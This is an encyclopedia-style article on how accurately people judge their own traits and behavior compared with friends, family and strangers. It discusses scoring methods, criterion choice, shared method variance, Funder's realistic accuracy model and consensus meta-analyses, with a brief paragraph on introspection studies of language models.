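# Self versus observer accuracy in predicting a person's behavior and traits

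## The question, the people compared and how accuracy is scored

Research on self and observer accuracy compares how well people judge their own traits and behavior with how well others judge them. Most of it comes from personality and social psychology. In a typical study, a researcher asks a woman how talkative she is, asks her husband or a friend the same question, gets an independent measure of how much she talks, and checks whose answer fits the measure better. The woman is the target, her answer is a self-report, her husband's or friend's answer is an informant report, and the independent measure is the criterion. An observer is anyone else who judges the target, including a stranger.

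Most people expect a person to predict their own behavior more accurately than others can. The psychologists Vazire and Mehl (2008), in *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, measured that expectation before they tested it. Their research assistants recruited 61 residents of Austin, Texas, from among their own friends, classmates and relatives. For each of 25 everyday behaviors, such as commuting, arguing and watching television, participants rated side by side, on a seven-point scale, how accurately people predict how much they themselves do it and how accurately they predict how much others they know well do it. The average rating was higher for the self on all 25 behaviors, and the gap was statistically significant on all but laughing (5.15 for the self against 5.11 for others). The gap was widest for time spent alone (5.80 against 3.43), and even for time at work, where it was among the narrowest,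 it was nearly a full point. The average difference was a Cohen's d of .99, or about one standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individual scores scatter. Psychologists conventionally call anything above .8 large.

The study had few participants, most of them young and acquainted with the research team, and printing two scales side by side tends to encourage contrasting answers. This may partly explain the exact size of the gap. The layout alone is less likely to explain why the gap ran in the same direction on every behavior.

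Pronin, Kruger, Savitsky and colleagues (2001), in *You Don't Know Me, but I Know You*, found that college roommates believe they know themselves better than their peers know themselves. Vazire makes the same observation in *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), an essay for the National Humanities Center. If asked whether you know yourself better than anybody else does, you will probably say yes, but the same question about your roommate is "another story". Both beliefs cannot be true for everyone, because each person is also someone else's peer.

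Psychologists long assumed that people are the best judges of their own personality. Of the studies in the 2003 volume of the *Journal of Research in Personality* that assessed personality, 70 percent relied on self-reports alone. Vazire and Mehl also quote an anonymous reviewer who held that a person's self-ratings are the best criterion for that person's personality. If self-ratings defined the trait, people could never be wrong about themselves, and there would be nothing to investigate. In *Knowing Others and Being Known*, an article for a psychologists' association, Vazire credits a 1994 paper by Willem Hofstee with the opposite proposal, that reports by others should be the better measure.

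### Who judges, and what they judge

"Others" can mean a spouse of twenty years, a parent who now sees the target twice a year, a colleague who knows the target only at work, or a stranger who has watched a short video. Connelly and Ones (2010), in *An Other Perspective on Personality*, pooled studies of 44,178 targets whose raters ranged from family and friends to complete strangers, and found that a rating's accuracy depends on how close the rater is to the target. Observers now also include programs that can estimate how outgoing someone is from digital records. A finding about one kind of observer, such as friends, therefore can't be assumed to hold for another, such as strangers or software.

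Studies also differ in what is judged. Much of the research concerns traits, which are characteristic patterns of thought, feeling and behavior. Noba's *Personality Traits*, a textbook chapter, gives three conditions for a trait. People must show it with some consistency across situations, so that someone talkative at home tends to be talkative at work. It must be fairly stable over the years. People must also differ on it, so walking on two legs is not a trait.

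The standard list of traits is the Big Five, which researchers found by looking for statistical clusters among the words people use to describe one another.

- Extraversion is the tendency to be sociable, talkative and energetic. Someone low on it would rather read at home than go to a loud party.
- Agreeableness runs from good-natured and helpful at the high end to rude and uncooperative at the low end.
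- Conscientiousness is the tendency to be organized, punctual and hardworking, as against careless and unreliable.
- Openness is an appetite for new ideas, art and ways of living. People low on it have narrower interests and tend to be down-to-earth.
- Emotional stability is the tendency to stay calm and secure. Many questionnaires score its opposite, neuroticism, the tendency to worry and to feel bad often.

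The Big Five traits are continuous dimensions, and most people score near the middle. "Introvert" is shorthand for someone with a lowish extraversion score, not a separate kind of person. The traits are also mostly independent, so a judge who rates a friend's extraversion accurately may still not know how conscientious the friend is.

Habits, such as how much time someone spends on the phone or how often they go to the gym, are narrower than traits. A single future act, such as whether a student will hand in an essay by Friday, is narrower still. The accidents of particular days tend to cancel out in a trait or habit, which sums up many occasions, but not in a single act. The psychologist Walter Mischel argued in 1968 that behavior varies so much between situations that broad traits might be partly an illusion in the observer's mind. If he had been wholly right, neither the self nor anyone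 else could judge traits accurately, because there would be little to judge.

In 2026 a panel of 17 psychologists tried to settle what their field agrees on about self-knowledge, which they defined as the extent to which a person accurately perceives their own stable characteristics and momentary states. The panel concluded that self-knowledge is specific to domains, according to the Max Planck Institute's *How Well Do People Know Themselves* (2026). Someone who knows how good they are at mathematics may have little idea how they will react in an emotional situation. The panel agreed less on whether a general factor of self-knowledge also exists, according to *A consensus statement on self-knowledge conceptualization, measurement, outcomes, and changeability*.

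### Two scores for the same judgments

The two common ways to score judgments against a criterion can give opposite results.

The accuracy correlation measures whether the judgments put people in the right order, with roughly the right spacing. Write j for the judgment of each target, c for that target's criterion score, and j̄ and c̄ for the averages over all targets. Then

r = Σ(j − j̄)(c − c̄) / √[Σ(j − j̄)² × Σ(c − c̄)²]

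The correlation is +1 when the judgments rise exactly linearly with the criterion, 0 when there is no linear relation, and −1 when the judgments fall exactly linearly as the criterion rises. Mean-level bias is j̄ − c̄, the mean judgment minus the mean criterion value. It is positive when the judgments overstate the criterion on average and negative when they understate it.

In an invented example of how much self and observer accuracy can differ, five people each estimate how many hours they exercise in a week, a friend of each makes the same estimate, and a reliable tracker records the actual hours.

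| Person | True hours | Own estimate | Friend's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Ben | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Carla | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Dev | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Elin | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Average | 3 | 5 | 3 |

Everyone overstates their own exercise by two hours, so the self-reports have a mean-level bias of +2, which is large when the true average is 3. Their accuracy correlation is still a perfect 1.0, because each person's estimate is exactly as far above or below the average estimate as their true hours are above or below the true average. The friends' estimates have no mean-level bias because their errors cancel. But the friends rank Dev, who exercises a good deal, below Ana, who hardly exercises, and their accuracy correlation is .30.

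Whether people or their friends are more accurate depends on the question. A city planner who wants to know the total amount of exercise should use the friends' estimates, which add up to the true 15 hours, while the self-reports add up to 25. The friends are also closer on individuals, missing by 1.6 hours on average compared with 2 for the self-reports. But a doctor looking for the least active patient should ask the patients. If the doctor knows that everyone adds two hours, subtracting them makes the self-reports perfect, while no such correction would do the same for the friends' estimates. The doctor can learn this only from a criterion, though, and one is seldom available in ordinary life.

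Personality researchers mostly report correlations because trait ratings have no natural unit. It is unclear, for example, what it would mean to overstate agreeableness by one point on a 7-point scale. Forecasts of hours, dollars or days do have units, and for these the bias is often more interesting than the correlation. A whole group can be badly wrong in the same direction without changing the correlation. If all five people in the table had given double their true hours, the correlation would still have been 1.0.

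Real judges' ratings can also be too high in absolute terms but accurate in relative terms. The National Humanities Center essay reports that friends and relatives consistently rated people more favorably than those people rated themselves, but were better at telling the highest scorers from the lowest on qualities such as intelligence.

A correlation can also be calculated across the traits of a single person, which is easy to confuse with the kind in the table. *The unique and combined benefits of accuracy and positive bias in relationships* (Lackenbauer, Campbell and colleagues, 2010) borrows an example in which Tom rates himself 4, 5, 5 and 6 on four traits and his partner Mary rates him 5, 6, 6 and 7. Mary rates Tom one point higher than he rates himself on every trait, and her ratings correlate perfectly with his, at +1.0. Ratings of 7, 5, 7 and 5 would be just as generous on average,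 but the correlation would be −.71. This correlation measures how well Mary knows which of Tom's traits are strongest, whereas the accuracy correlation across targets measures how well a judge knows which people are highest on one trait. A judge might be good at either without the other. Because Tom's own ratings are the standard, the example cannot show whether Tom is right.

### Noise, and what a second judge adds

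Every rating contains some noise. A friend who answers 5 on Monday might answer 4 on Thursday. Reliability, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in a set of scores that reflects real, repeatable differences. Noise pulls correlations toward zero. In the standard model of measurement error, the expected correlation is the noise-free correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If judgments would correlate .50 with the criterion without noise, and both have a reliability of .64, the study will show about .32. A low correlation may therefore come from a poor judge, a vague questionnaire or a criterion measured in an unusual week.

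Averaging several raters removes some of the noise in their ratings. If the ratings of any two friends correlate at r, the average of k friends has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), so three friends whose ratings correlate at .30 yield an average with a reliability of about .56. Self-ratings cannot benefit in this way, because only one person can give them. A study that compares the average of three friends with a single self-report therefore gives the friends an advantage that does not depend on how well any one of them knows the target. Whether that is unfair depends on the purpose of the comparison. An employer who can call three referees does get the benefit of the average, but someone wondering whether their best friend knows them better than they know themselves needs to know how accurate one friend is.

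A further question is whether a second judge's ratings make predictions more accurate than the first judge's ratings alone. Psychologists call this incremental validity. *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment* (Hunsley and Meyer, 2003) traces the concept to Lee Sechrest, who argued in 1963 that a test meant for practical use must improve on predictions from information that is easy to get anyway. Self-reports are usually easier to get than informant reports, so by this standard informant reports must improve on predictions from self-reports.

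Researchers test for it with regression, which finds the weighted combination of predictors that best fits the criterion. R² is the share of the variation in the criterion that this combination accounts for. Suppose that self-reports and a friend's reports each correlate .30 with the criterion. Either source alone gives an R² of .09. If the two correlate .40 with each other, using both raises R² to about .13. If they were unrelated, it would reach .18, and if they were identical, it would stay at .09. How much a second judge adds therefore depends on both accuracy and how much the judge's information overlaps with the first's. A spouse who is somewhat less accurate than the target can still be worth asking. Hunsley and Meyer warn that the order of entry matters, because any variation that both sources account for is credited to the one entered first.

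### Agreement is not accuracy

Researchers often compare two opinions of a person instead of checking either against the truth, because opinions are much easier to collect. The correlation between self-reports and observers' reports is called self-other agreement, and agreement among different observers is called consensus. Both bear on accuracy, because two judges who rank people perfectly must agree perfectly. Weak agreement therefore means that at least one judge is fairly inaccurate.

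Agreement between raters does not show that they are accurate. Connelly and Ones point out that observers may agree because they hold the same stereotypes. Five strangers might all judge a man conscientious because he wears glasses, even if he often misses deadlines. Friends may also agree with a target's self-ratings because they have listened to his account of himself for years. In Vazire and Mehl's comparison of ratings with recorded daily behavior, self-ratings and informant ratings correlated .38 with each other on average, but each correlated only .26 with the recordings. Limitations of the recordings may explain some of that gap.

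Equal averages are even weaker evidence of accuracy. *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports*, a meta-analysis, pooled data from 33,033 people across many studies to compare the average self-report with the average informant report on the Big Five. The overall difference was under 0.04 standard deviations, and it became moderate only when the informants were strangers. This is evidence against the idea that people generally rate themselves more favorably than those who know them do. But both groups could still be too favorable by the same amount, and equal averages don't show whether either group ranks people in the right order.

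Disagreement can mislead too, because the judges may have different things in mind. Vazire describes Laura, who says she is shy while her friends say she is not. Laura may like company and talk a fair amount, but feel anxious while doing so. She notices her feelings, while her friends notice her behavior, and "shy" can refer to either. Anyone comparing Laura's accuracy with her friends' must first decide which of the two the word means.

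Researchers have recently begun to make the same comparison with language models, asking whether a model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that no observer could get from the same outward evidence. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes that a model with such access should report on its own state better than a second model given the same prompt and output. Psychologists can't match the evidence this closely, since nobody can give a husband and wife identical evidence about the wife. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), describes the results so far as mixed. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports one of the less favorable results, in which models' answers about themselves fitted their own behavior at +0.27 and other models' behavior at +0.25.

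## What a judgment of a person is checked against

The exercise example was easy to score because a tracker can record hours of exercise, but no instrument records how agreeable or conscientious someone is. Researchers see only some of a trait's effects, such as what a woman did in a laboratory one afternoon, what she wrote in a diary, or whether she kept her job, so they have to check judgments of her against a stand-in for the trait. Psychologists call the difficulty of finding a good stand-in the criterion problem. In several well-known studies, the choice of stand-in seems to have largely determined whether the self or the observer looked more accurate.

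### Cronbach's case against a single accuracy score

In the early 1950s researchers often used the target's own self-description as the criterion, which made the target right by definition. Two people would each fill in a personality questionnaire about themselves, and one of them would then fill it in again as he thought the other had. The closer his guesses were to the other person's real answers, the higher researchers rated his "empathy" or "social sensitivity".

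In *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"* (1954), the psychologist Lee Cronbach objected mainly to the scoring. This technical report, revised as a journal article in 1955, is mostly algebra. Suppose a judge guesses the answers of N people to k questionnaire items. Let y be a guess and x the real answer, with a bar for an average over everything, over one person (o) or over one item (i). Cronbach showed that the judge's squared error, summed over items and averaged over people, splits exactly into four parts. He named two of them "accuracy", but a larger value of any of the four means a worse judge.

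- Elevation, k(ȳ − x̄)², is the gap between the judge's average guess and the average answer. A judge who favors the top end of the scale loses points here, whatever he knows about anybody.
- Differential elevation, (k/N) Σₒ[(ȳₒ − ȳ) − (x̄ₒ − x̄)]², is error about which people give higher answers than others across the whole questionnaire.
- Stereotype accuracy, Σᵢ[(ȳᵢ − ȳ) − (x̄ᵢ − x̄)]², is error about which items people in general rate high. To do well, a judge need only know what a typical person is like.
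- Differential accuracy, (1/N) Σₒ Σᵢ(y′ − x′)², is error about who is high on what. The prime marks what remains of a score after subtracting the person's and the item's departures from the overall average, and the average itself. This comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by knowing someone.

An invented example shows why a judge's total squared error can mislead. On seven-point scales, Rosa rates herself 6 for talkative and 4 for tidy, and Theo rates himself 4 and 6. One judge guesses 5 for everything. Another guesses 7 and 5 for Rosa, and 5 and 7 for Theo. Every guess is one point off, so both judges have a total squared error of 4. But the first judge's guesses don't distinguish Rosa from Theo, while the second judge's guesses match the differences between them exactly and are all one point too high.

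Cronbach found the same ambiguity in published work. In one study, group leaders were better than other members at estimating what percentage of the group agreed with various statements. This might mean that leaders understand their groups, or that they were more sensible about which part of the percentage scale to use. Lorge and Diamond had shown how much the use of the scale can matter by asking judges to estimate how many people would pass each item on an ability test. The worst judges' estimates correlated .56 with the items' true difficulty. After these judges heard the true figures for a few items, the correlation rose to .73, the same as the best judges' initial correlation.

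He also worked out how much a judge's guesses should vary from person to person. If guesses correlate r with the truth, the part of the squared error that depends on their spread is σ_y² + σ_x² − 2rσ_xσ_y, where σ_y is the standard deviation of the guesses and σ_x that of the true scores. It is smallest when σ_y = rσ_x. A judge with some insight can therefore do worse than one with none if the guesses vary too much. For example, suppose a teacher's guesses at pupils' IQs are right on average and correlate .40 with the real scores, which have a standard deviation of 16. If she spreads her guesses as widely as the real scores, her typical (root-mean-square) error is 17.5 points, compared with 16 if she called every child average. Her typical error is smallest, at 14.7 points, when her guesses have a standard deviation of 6.4.

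As an illustration, Cronbach used data from Cornell University, where eight candidates for interviewing jobs interviewed one another and predicted one another's answers to questions such as how much at ease they had felt. They predicted which answers were common well, with an average correlation of roughly .7, but the correlations measuring how well they told one person from another were generally low. Cronbach warned against generalizing from eight people and asked only that researchers measure the components separately.

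Many researchers stopped studying whether people judge personality accurately. A 1979 textbook by Schneider, Hastorf and Ellsworth described hardly any remaining interest in the question, but a good deal of interest in the errors people make.

The accuracy correlation answers much of Cronbach's objection because it is computed for one trait at a time and ignores the level and spread of the ratings. The judge who rated Rosa and Theo too generously would still get a perfect correlation. Part of the problem remains, though, because in most studies of self and observer accuracy every target has a different judge. If Rosa's friend rates generously and Theo's rates harshly, that difference adds noise to the ranking of Rosa and Theo.

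### Choosing a stand-in

Better statistics don't settle which criterion a judgment of a person should be checked against. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski argued in 1989 that a criterion always rests on somebody's judgment too. If a researcher marks a man's self-rating as wrong because three coders found him less friendly than he claims to be, the researcher has decided to trust the coders. Kruglanski separated three things that people mean by accuracy: a match with a criterion, agreement with other people, and usefulness to whoever holds the belief. A belief can be accurate in one of these senses but not in another. A manager's colleagues may all share her opinion that an employee is lazy, and the opinion may help her plan the week, but it may still not fit the hours he works.

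David Funder and Stephen West gave a more practical answer in 1993. They argued that no single criterion settles whether a judgment is accurate, so researchers should collect several imperfect indicators: consensus among observers, agreement between self and observers, and the prediction of behavior. *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, gives two tests: whether judgments agree with one another and whether they predict what people do. Connelly and Ones used all three of Funder and West's indicators in their meta-analyses.

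Of the three criteria, only the prediction of behavior can be used to determine whether the self or an observer is more accurate. Consensus concerns only observers, and self-other agreement doesn't indicate which of the two is nearer the truth.

According to Vazire and Mehl, a behavioral criterion should be independent of both judges and should represent how the person behaves in ordinary life. They argue that before their study, researchers always had to give up at least one of these requirements.

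### Behavior in the laboratory

Many researchers have filmed people in a laboratory and had strangers code their behavior, so that the measure is independent of the people whose judgments are being tested. Kolar, Funder and Colvin did this in 1996 with the Riverside Behavioral Q-Sort, a set of behavior descriptions that coders sort by how well each one fits the person on film. According to Vazire and Mehl's review, informants' ratings had an average correlation of .44 with the codings, compared with .28 for self-ratings.

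John and Robins reported a wider gap in 1994. Their participants worked on a managerial task in a group and then evaluated their own and one another's performance, while psychologists rated everyone. Participants' evaluations of their peers correlated .84 with the psychologists' ratings, and their evaluations of themselves .58. The criterion was expert opinion about performance, not a count of what people did. The psychologists and the peers had also both watched each participant from the outside, in the same meeting, which may explain some of the peers' advantage.

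In *Accuracy of Behavioral Predictions at Zero Acquaintance*, Levesque and Kenny (1993) put 80 women into groups of four strangers. According to Kenny's later description, each woman rated the other three and predicted their behavior, such as how much they would talk, before any of them had interacted. Each woman then had a five-minute videotaped conversation with each of the others, and coders measured the predicted behaviors. Vazire and Mehl report that the strangers' predictions of extraverted behavior correlated .65 with the codings on average, and the women's predictions of their own behavior correlated .39.

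This result concerns what the strangers agreed on. If the group as a whole expected a woman to be talkative, she tended to talk a lot with everyone. Predictions about how she would behave with one particular partner were not accurate. So the study does not show that any single stranger knew a woman better than she knew herself. Three judges also have an advantage over one because averaging their predictions reduces noise.

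The strangers' predictions did not fit their own conversations especially well. They should have if each stranger's expectations had affected only her own conversation, for instance by leading her to give a partner she expected to be chatty more room to talk. An expectation that all three partners shared could still have had some effect.

Laboratory studies don't always favor observers. Spain, Eaton and Funder (2000) videotaped targets talking with a stranger of the opposite sex and coded their behavior. The targets and two people who knew each of them well also rated the targets' personalities. Self-ratings predicted extraverted behavior better than the informants' ratings did, but they had no such advantage for behavior related to neuroticism. Vazire and Mehl mention this study only for its results on emotion, which makes the laboratory evidence look more uniform than it is.

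When behavior is filmed, several people can watch the same five minutes and check one another. But five minutes with a stranger, in front of a camera, may be quite unlike the rest of the week, because people manage the impression they make, guess what the experimenter wants and respond to an odd situation. A quiet man who can be charming for a short while will look like an extravert on film, and his wife, who has seen him at many dinners and calls him quiet, will seem to have misjudged him.

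### Diaries, phone prompts and shared method variance

Researchers usually find out what people do and feel in ordinary life by asking them. Spain and colleagues also gave their targets a beeper (today it would be a phone) that prompted them at four random times a day for eight days to rate their positive and negative emotions. Targets' self-ratings of extraversion and neuroticism predicted these daily emotions consistently better than informants' ratings did.

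Shrauger and colleagues (1996) asked people and those close to them to predict events in the person's life, such as playing cards, forgetting an appointment or telling a joke that falls flat. Six months later, the person reported which events had happened. Judged against these reports, people's own predictions were more accurate than those of people close to them. In both studies, the person being judged supplied both the self-prediction and the report used to check it.

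Two reports from the same person can correlate for reasons unrelated to the trait, an effect called shared method variance. Some people choose high numbers on every scale. Others like to think of themselves as lively, and this will show in both their questionnaire and their diary.

A simple model shows how much a shared reporting habit can distort a comparison of self and observer accuracy. Let every measure have a standard deviation of 1, and let a loading be the correlation between a measure and one of the things that influence it. A woman's self-rating of sociability and her diary each load .5 on her real sociability and .5 on a reporting habit. Her friend's rating and an audio recording of her week each load .5 on her real sociability and 0 on the habit. The trait and the habit are unrelated, and everything else is random error.

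The correlation between two measures is then the sum of the products of their loadings on each influence they share. The self-rating and the diary share two influences, so their correlation is (.5 × .5) + (.5 × .5) = .50. The friend's rating and the diary share only the trait, so their correlation is .5 × .5 = .25.

| | Against the diary | Against the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | .50 | .25 |
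| Friend's rating | .25 | .25 |

The comparison with the recording shows that the woman and her friend know equally well how sociable she is. A researcher who had only the diary would conclude that she is twice as accurate as her friend.

Checking against the diary can even make the worse judge look better. Suppose the friend is the better judge, with a loading of .7 on the trait. The friend is then ahead of the self against the recording, .35 to .25, but behind against the diary, .35 to .50. To match the self against the diary, the friend would need a loading of 1.0, which means knowing the trait without error.

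The size of the correlation doesn't reveal this. Self-rating and diary would also correlate .50 if there were no reporting habit and both measures loaded .71 on the trait. In that case the self really would be the better judge, and the self-rating would also correlate more strongly with the recording than the friend's rating would (.35 versus .25). Telling the two situations apart requires an independent criterion.

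For that reason, Shrauger and colleagues' result is hard to interpret. People may well know more than observers about their own next six months, since they know their plans, including which card games they have promised to join. But someone who thinks of herself as forgetful is also more likely to predict a missed appointment and to recall one six months later. Other people could, in principle, have confirmed events such as card games and missed appointments.

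### Life outcomes and recordings

Researchers can check judgments of some outcomes against institutional and medical records, without asking either judge. Oltmanns, Turkheimer and their colleagues collected self-ratings and others' ratings of personality disorders in military trainees. Adding others' ratings to self-ratings often improved predictions of outcomes such as early discharge. However, many personality disorders are characterized by a lack of self-awareness, so self-ratings of them may be unusually inaccurate.

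Outcomes matter in themselves, but they are imprecise measures of a trait. Divorce, for example, depends on the spouse, money and the year as well as on the person's agreeableness, so even a perfect judgment of agreeableness will correlate only weakly with it. Many outcomes are also other people's decisions, such as a superior's discharge of a recruit, a teacher's grade or a supervisor's rating of job performance. If a recruit strikes everyone as unreliable, his comrades' ratings and the decision to discharge him may both reflect that reputation, deserved or not. This favors observers, just as checking judgments against a diary favors the self. Observers don't have this advantage for outcomes that depend on nobody's opinion, such as survival after an illness.

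Vazire and Mehl tried to meet both of their demands by having participants carry a small audio recorder through four days of ordinary life. Coders can hear from the recordings when someone is talking, laughing, arguing or sitting in a class, and neither the target nor the friends take part in the coding. Four days is a short sample, but Mehl and colleagues had found earlier that differences between people in such sounds stay fairly stable over four weeks. The recordings give neither judge a built-in advantage on talkativeness. They miss whatever makes no noise, including reading, worrying and most of what goes on in a person's head, so they can't be used to test who knows more about a person's anxieties.

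### Who decides that an act occurred

One objection to this coding is that coders are observers too. When a psychologist scores a videotape for friendliness and a friend's rating fits the score better than the target's own rating does, the friend and the psychologist may only share an impression of the target. Suppose, in the model, that the friend's rating and the coders' scores each load .5 on the trait and .5 on an impression that the target's cheerful face gives to observers, while the self-rating loads .5 on the trait alone. The friend's rating then correlates .50 with the coders' scores and the self-rating only .25, although the friend knows no more about the trait than the target does.

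How serious this is depends on what the coders have to decide. Gosling, John and colleagues (1998) compared people's reports of their own acts in a laboratory task with codings that observers made as the acts occurred. According to Vazire and Mehl's summary, people were accurate about some acts, such as telling a joke, and inaccurate about others, such as interrupting. A joke is a fairly distinct event, but whether someone interrupted depends on whether the other speaker had finished, and the two speakers may honestly disagree about that. If coders count five interruptions by a man who remembers one, the coders are not necessarily right.

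Researchers can respond by making the coding more mechanical. Coders who have never met the target can count seconds of speech, or moments when two voices overlap, with little room for interpretation. Levesque and Kenny's finding is more persuasive for talkativeness than it would be for warmth, because the amount someone talks is close to a plain quantity. But mechanical coding also narrows the criterion. Overlapping voices may be a sign of rudeness or of two old friends enjoying themselves, and a count can't distinguish between them.

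Feelings raise the opposite difficulty because, as Kenny notes, people have access to inner experiences that others lack, and no camera or microphone can record how sad someone is. *Accurate Self-Knowledge* (W. W. Norton) states that people have better insight into their own emotions than anyone else does, citing Spain and colleagues among others. But Spain and colleagues used the targets' own ratings as the criterion for emotion, so reporting habits may have inflated the self's advantage.

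It is still reasonable to conclude that people know more about their own emotions than observers do. A report of sadness made while the person feels sad is about as close to the feeling as any outside evidence can get, and much closer than a general self-description on a questionnaire. The evidence is much weaker on how much more people know, because that depends on how much of the correlation comes from habit.

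### Whether trait ratings measure behavior at all

Sergei Shchebetenko's recent theoretical paper *Personality Reported* takes the doubt about self-reports further. Shchebetenko points out that psychologists define traits as stable regularities but usually measure them by asking for descriptions. A description expresses what he calls an attribution, a belief that a person has a certain characteristic. On his account, the belief may draw on real conduct, but also on a few memorable episodes, comparisons with other people, feedback from others and how attractive the trait word sounds. A rating, whether from oneself or a friend, is therefore direct evidence of the belief and only indirect evidence of the behavior.

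The same argument applies to answers collected through phone prompts. Whole trait theory, an influential account, treats a trait as the distribution of a person's momentary states, which researchers estimate by asking people many times how talkative, bold or energetic they are at that moment. Shchebetenko objects that each answer is another small attribution, in the same vocabulary as the questionnaire. He also proposes that people interpret an episode partly in light of what they already believe about themselves. A woman who thinks of herself as outgoing may come home from an ordinary dinner and record that she was talkative. Averaging thirty such answers gives a steadier estimate of how she sees her days, but her belief about herself has influenced all thirty. In the worked example, that belief would be part of the reporting habit.

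Shchebetenko recommends seeking better evidence of regularities in repeated records of things close to the event, such as vocalizations, speaking turns, movement and response times. He admits that these also involve some interpretation, and he distinguishes degrees of it. Someone who classifies carrying another person's bag as assistance is interpreting an episode, whereas someone who calls the carrier compassionate for it is judging a personality.

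"Mediation is not fabrication," he writes, and he thinks trait ratings probably owe much of their usefulness to being partly grounded in conduct. His paper offers a model and testable propositions but no new data, so he leaves the question of how closely ratings match conduct to future research. Trait scores do predict health, relationships and work, but this doesn't show how closely they match conduct. A belief about oneself could affect what one attempts, and a reputation could affect what others allow, even if both are somewhat wrong about how the person usually behaves.

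## How observers form accurate judgments of a person

Observers can't see a trait directly, so they infer it from some of what a person says and does. In 1995 David Funder published the realistic accuracy model, which describes four stages by which such an inference can succeed. First, the person must do something informative about the trait (relevance), and it must happen where the observer can perceive it (availability). The observer must then notice it (detection) and interpret it correctly (utilization).

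### One trait through the four stages

Emotional stability is a useful trait to follow through the stages because observers find it hard to judge. Nadia, an invented example, worries a lot, but her colleagues think she is calm.

Observers can judge a person's anxiety only if it affects what the person does. Almost everyone on a bus sits quietly, so an anxious passenger looks much like a relaxed one. Psychologists call this a strong situation, meaning that social norms leave people little room to behave differently. Funder's chapter for W. W. Norton contrasts it with a party, where it is easy to tell extraverts from introverts. Observers can better judge whether someone is anxious by watching that person under pressure. In *Accurate Judgments of Neuroticism at Zero Acquaintance*, Hirschmüller and colleagues (2015) filmed 50 people in a socially stressful situation and in three situations less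 relevant to neuroticism. Four separate groups of strangers judged how neurotic the people were, and the researchers compared these judgments with a combination of self-reports and informant reports. According to Funder's chapter, strangers judged neuroticism more accurately from the stressful situation.

Nadia's worrying must also be available to the observer. Much of it happens in her head or at three in the morning, when her husband may find her awake but her colleagues will not. She can make a worry available by talking about it, and what people talk about matters. In a 1984 study, participants listened to recorded interviews about the speakers' thoughts and feelings or about their daily activities, then rated the speakers on 100 traits. Interviews about thoughts and feelings gave listeners impressions closer to the speakers' own descriptions and to those of their close friends. Longer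 observation also helps. Carney and colleagues found in 2007 that five seconds of observation allowed some accuracy on extraversion, conscientiousness and intelligence, but that neuroticism, openness and agreeableness took at least several minutes.

Detection can fail even when the evidence is visible. Nadia's husband may be in the room while she rereads a harmless email from her manager four times, but miss it because he is looking at his phone. Tension also makes detection harder, so first dates and job interviews are poor occasions for judging someone.

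Even if he notices something, he can misread it. Suppose Nadia snaps at the children the evening before a presentation and he concludes that she has a bad temper. He now underrates her agreeableness and still doesn't understand that she is anxious.

*The Realistic Accuracy Model* (Letzring, 2019) describes the stages as multiplicative and each one as necessary, so an observer learns nothing if any stage fails completely. As a rough illustration, suppose each stage has a number between 0 and 1 for how much of the information gets through. If all four stages let through .8, the result is .8 × .8 × .8 × .8, or about .41, so four fairly good stages produce a mediocre judgment. If three stages let through .9 but relevance is only .1, the result is about .07, even though the four numbers average .70.

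An observer therefore gains most by improving the weakest stage. If relevance is .2 and the other three stages are at .8, accuracy is .10. Perfect interpretation (utilization) would raise it only to .13, while doubling relevance to .4 would raise it to .20. Funder notes that efforts to improve people's judgment have traditionally taught them to reason better, which affects only utilization. Observers can also weaken the earlier stages through their own behavior. If a boss loses his temper at bad news, his employees will hide their mistakes, and he will misjudge how well they work, however carefully he thinks.

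In the same model, accuracy depends on the judge, the target, the trait and the information. The target may matter more than the judge. In a study of 380 participants, Human and Biesanz estimated that people varied much more in how accurately others could judge them (a standard deviation of .20) than in how accurately they judged others (.04). People who are easy to judge tend to behave consistently, so acquaintances from separate parts of their lives describe them similarly.

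### Stereotypes and seeing the same thing

Two observers can agree about a person even if neither has seen anything informative. Kenny's PERSON model, named for its six components (personality, error, residual, stereotype, opinion and norm), separates the sources of agreement between observers. In the model, an observer forms an impression from a person's appearance and a series of acts, and appearance counts for less as the observer sees more acts.

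When two strangers have seen only Nadia's appearance, their consensus depends on how much of their reaction is a shared stereotype (S, with a variance of 4 in Kenny's standard values) and how much is private to each of them (the residual R, 16). The expected correlation between their judgments is S/(S + R) = 4/20, or .20. After they have seen very many of her acts, consensus depends on her consistent personality (P, 1) and each observer's idiosyncratic opinion of her (O, 1.5), and it approaches P/(P + O) = 1/2.5, or .40. It reaches .35 after only 26 acts. Consensus at most doubles, but its source shifts from stereotype alone to personality alone. Kenny estimates that the stereotype correlates .36 with personality, so it is somewhat accurate.

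The model also accounts for observers seeing the same act, which they tend to interpret similarly whether or not it is typical of the person. Kenny calls this shared interpretation the norm (N, 6), and the remaining variation in how observers interpret an act is error (E, 20). Leaving appearance aside, two people's interpretations of the same single act share P and N, or 7 of 28.5 units of variance, and should correlate about .25. If they watch different single acts, their interpretations share only P, and the correlation falls to about .04. Strangers who watch the same video of a person may therefore agree more than housemates who each saw that person on a different evening.

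In an experiment by Blackman and Funder (1998), strangers watched between one and six five-minute videotapes of a person in conversation and then described that person's personality. Consensus among the strangers did not change significantly, at .24 after five minutes and .26 after thirty. Their agreement with the person's own description rose significantly, from .21 to .27, but remained modest. Funder's explanation is that judges start from shared stereotypes and gradually replace them with what they have seen.

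### Agreement by trait and relationship

Connelly and Ones used Funder's model to organize their meta-analyses. The first pooled 1,510 estimates of consensus from 114 samples. Studies with many raters per target normally show higher agreement, so they converted every estimate to the correlation expected between two single observers. They then corrected for small day-to-day differences in each observer's ratings.

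**Consensus between two observers of the same kind**

| Observers | Extraversion | Conscientiousness | Openness | Emotional stability | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | .51 | .44 | .39 | .40 | .40 |
| Family | .53 | .43 | .47 | .44 | .31 |
| Friends | .55 | .46 | .53 | .45 | .43 |
| Housemates and roommates | .34 | .32 | .26 | .24 | .41 |
| Work colleagues | .44 | .40 | .36 | .34 | .37 |
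| Classmates and similar | .48 | .32 | .25 | .22 | .30 |
| Strangers | .48 | .34 | .37 | .27 | .33 |

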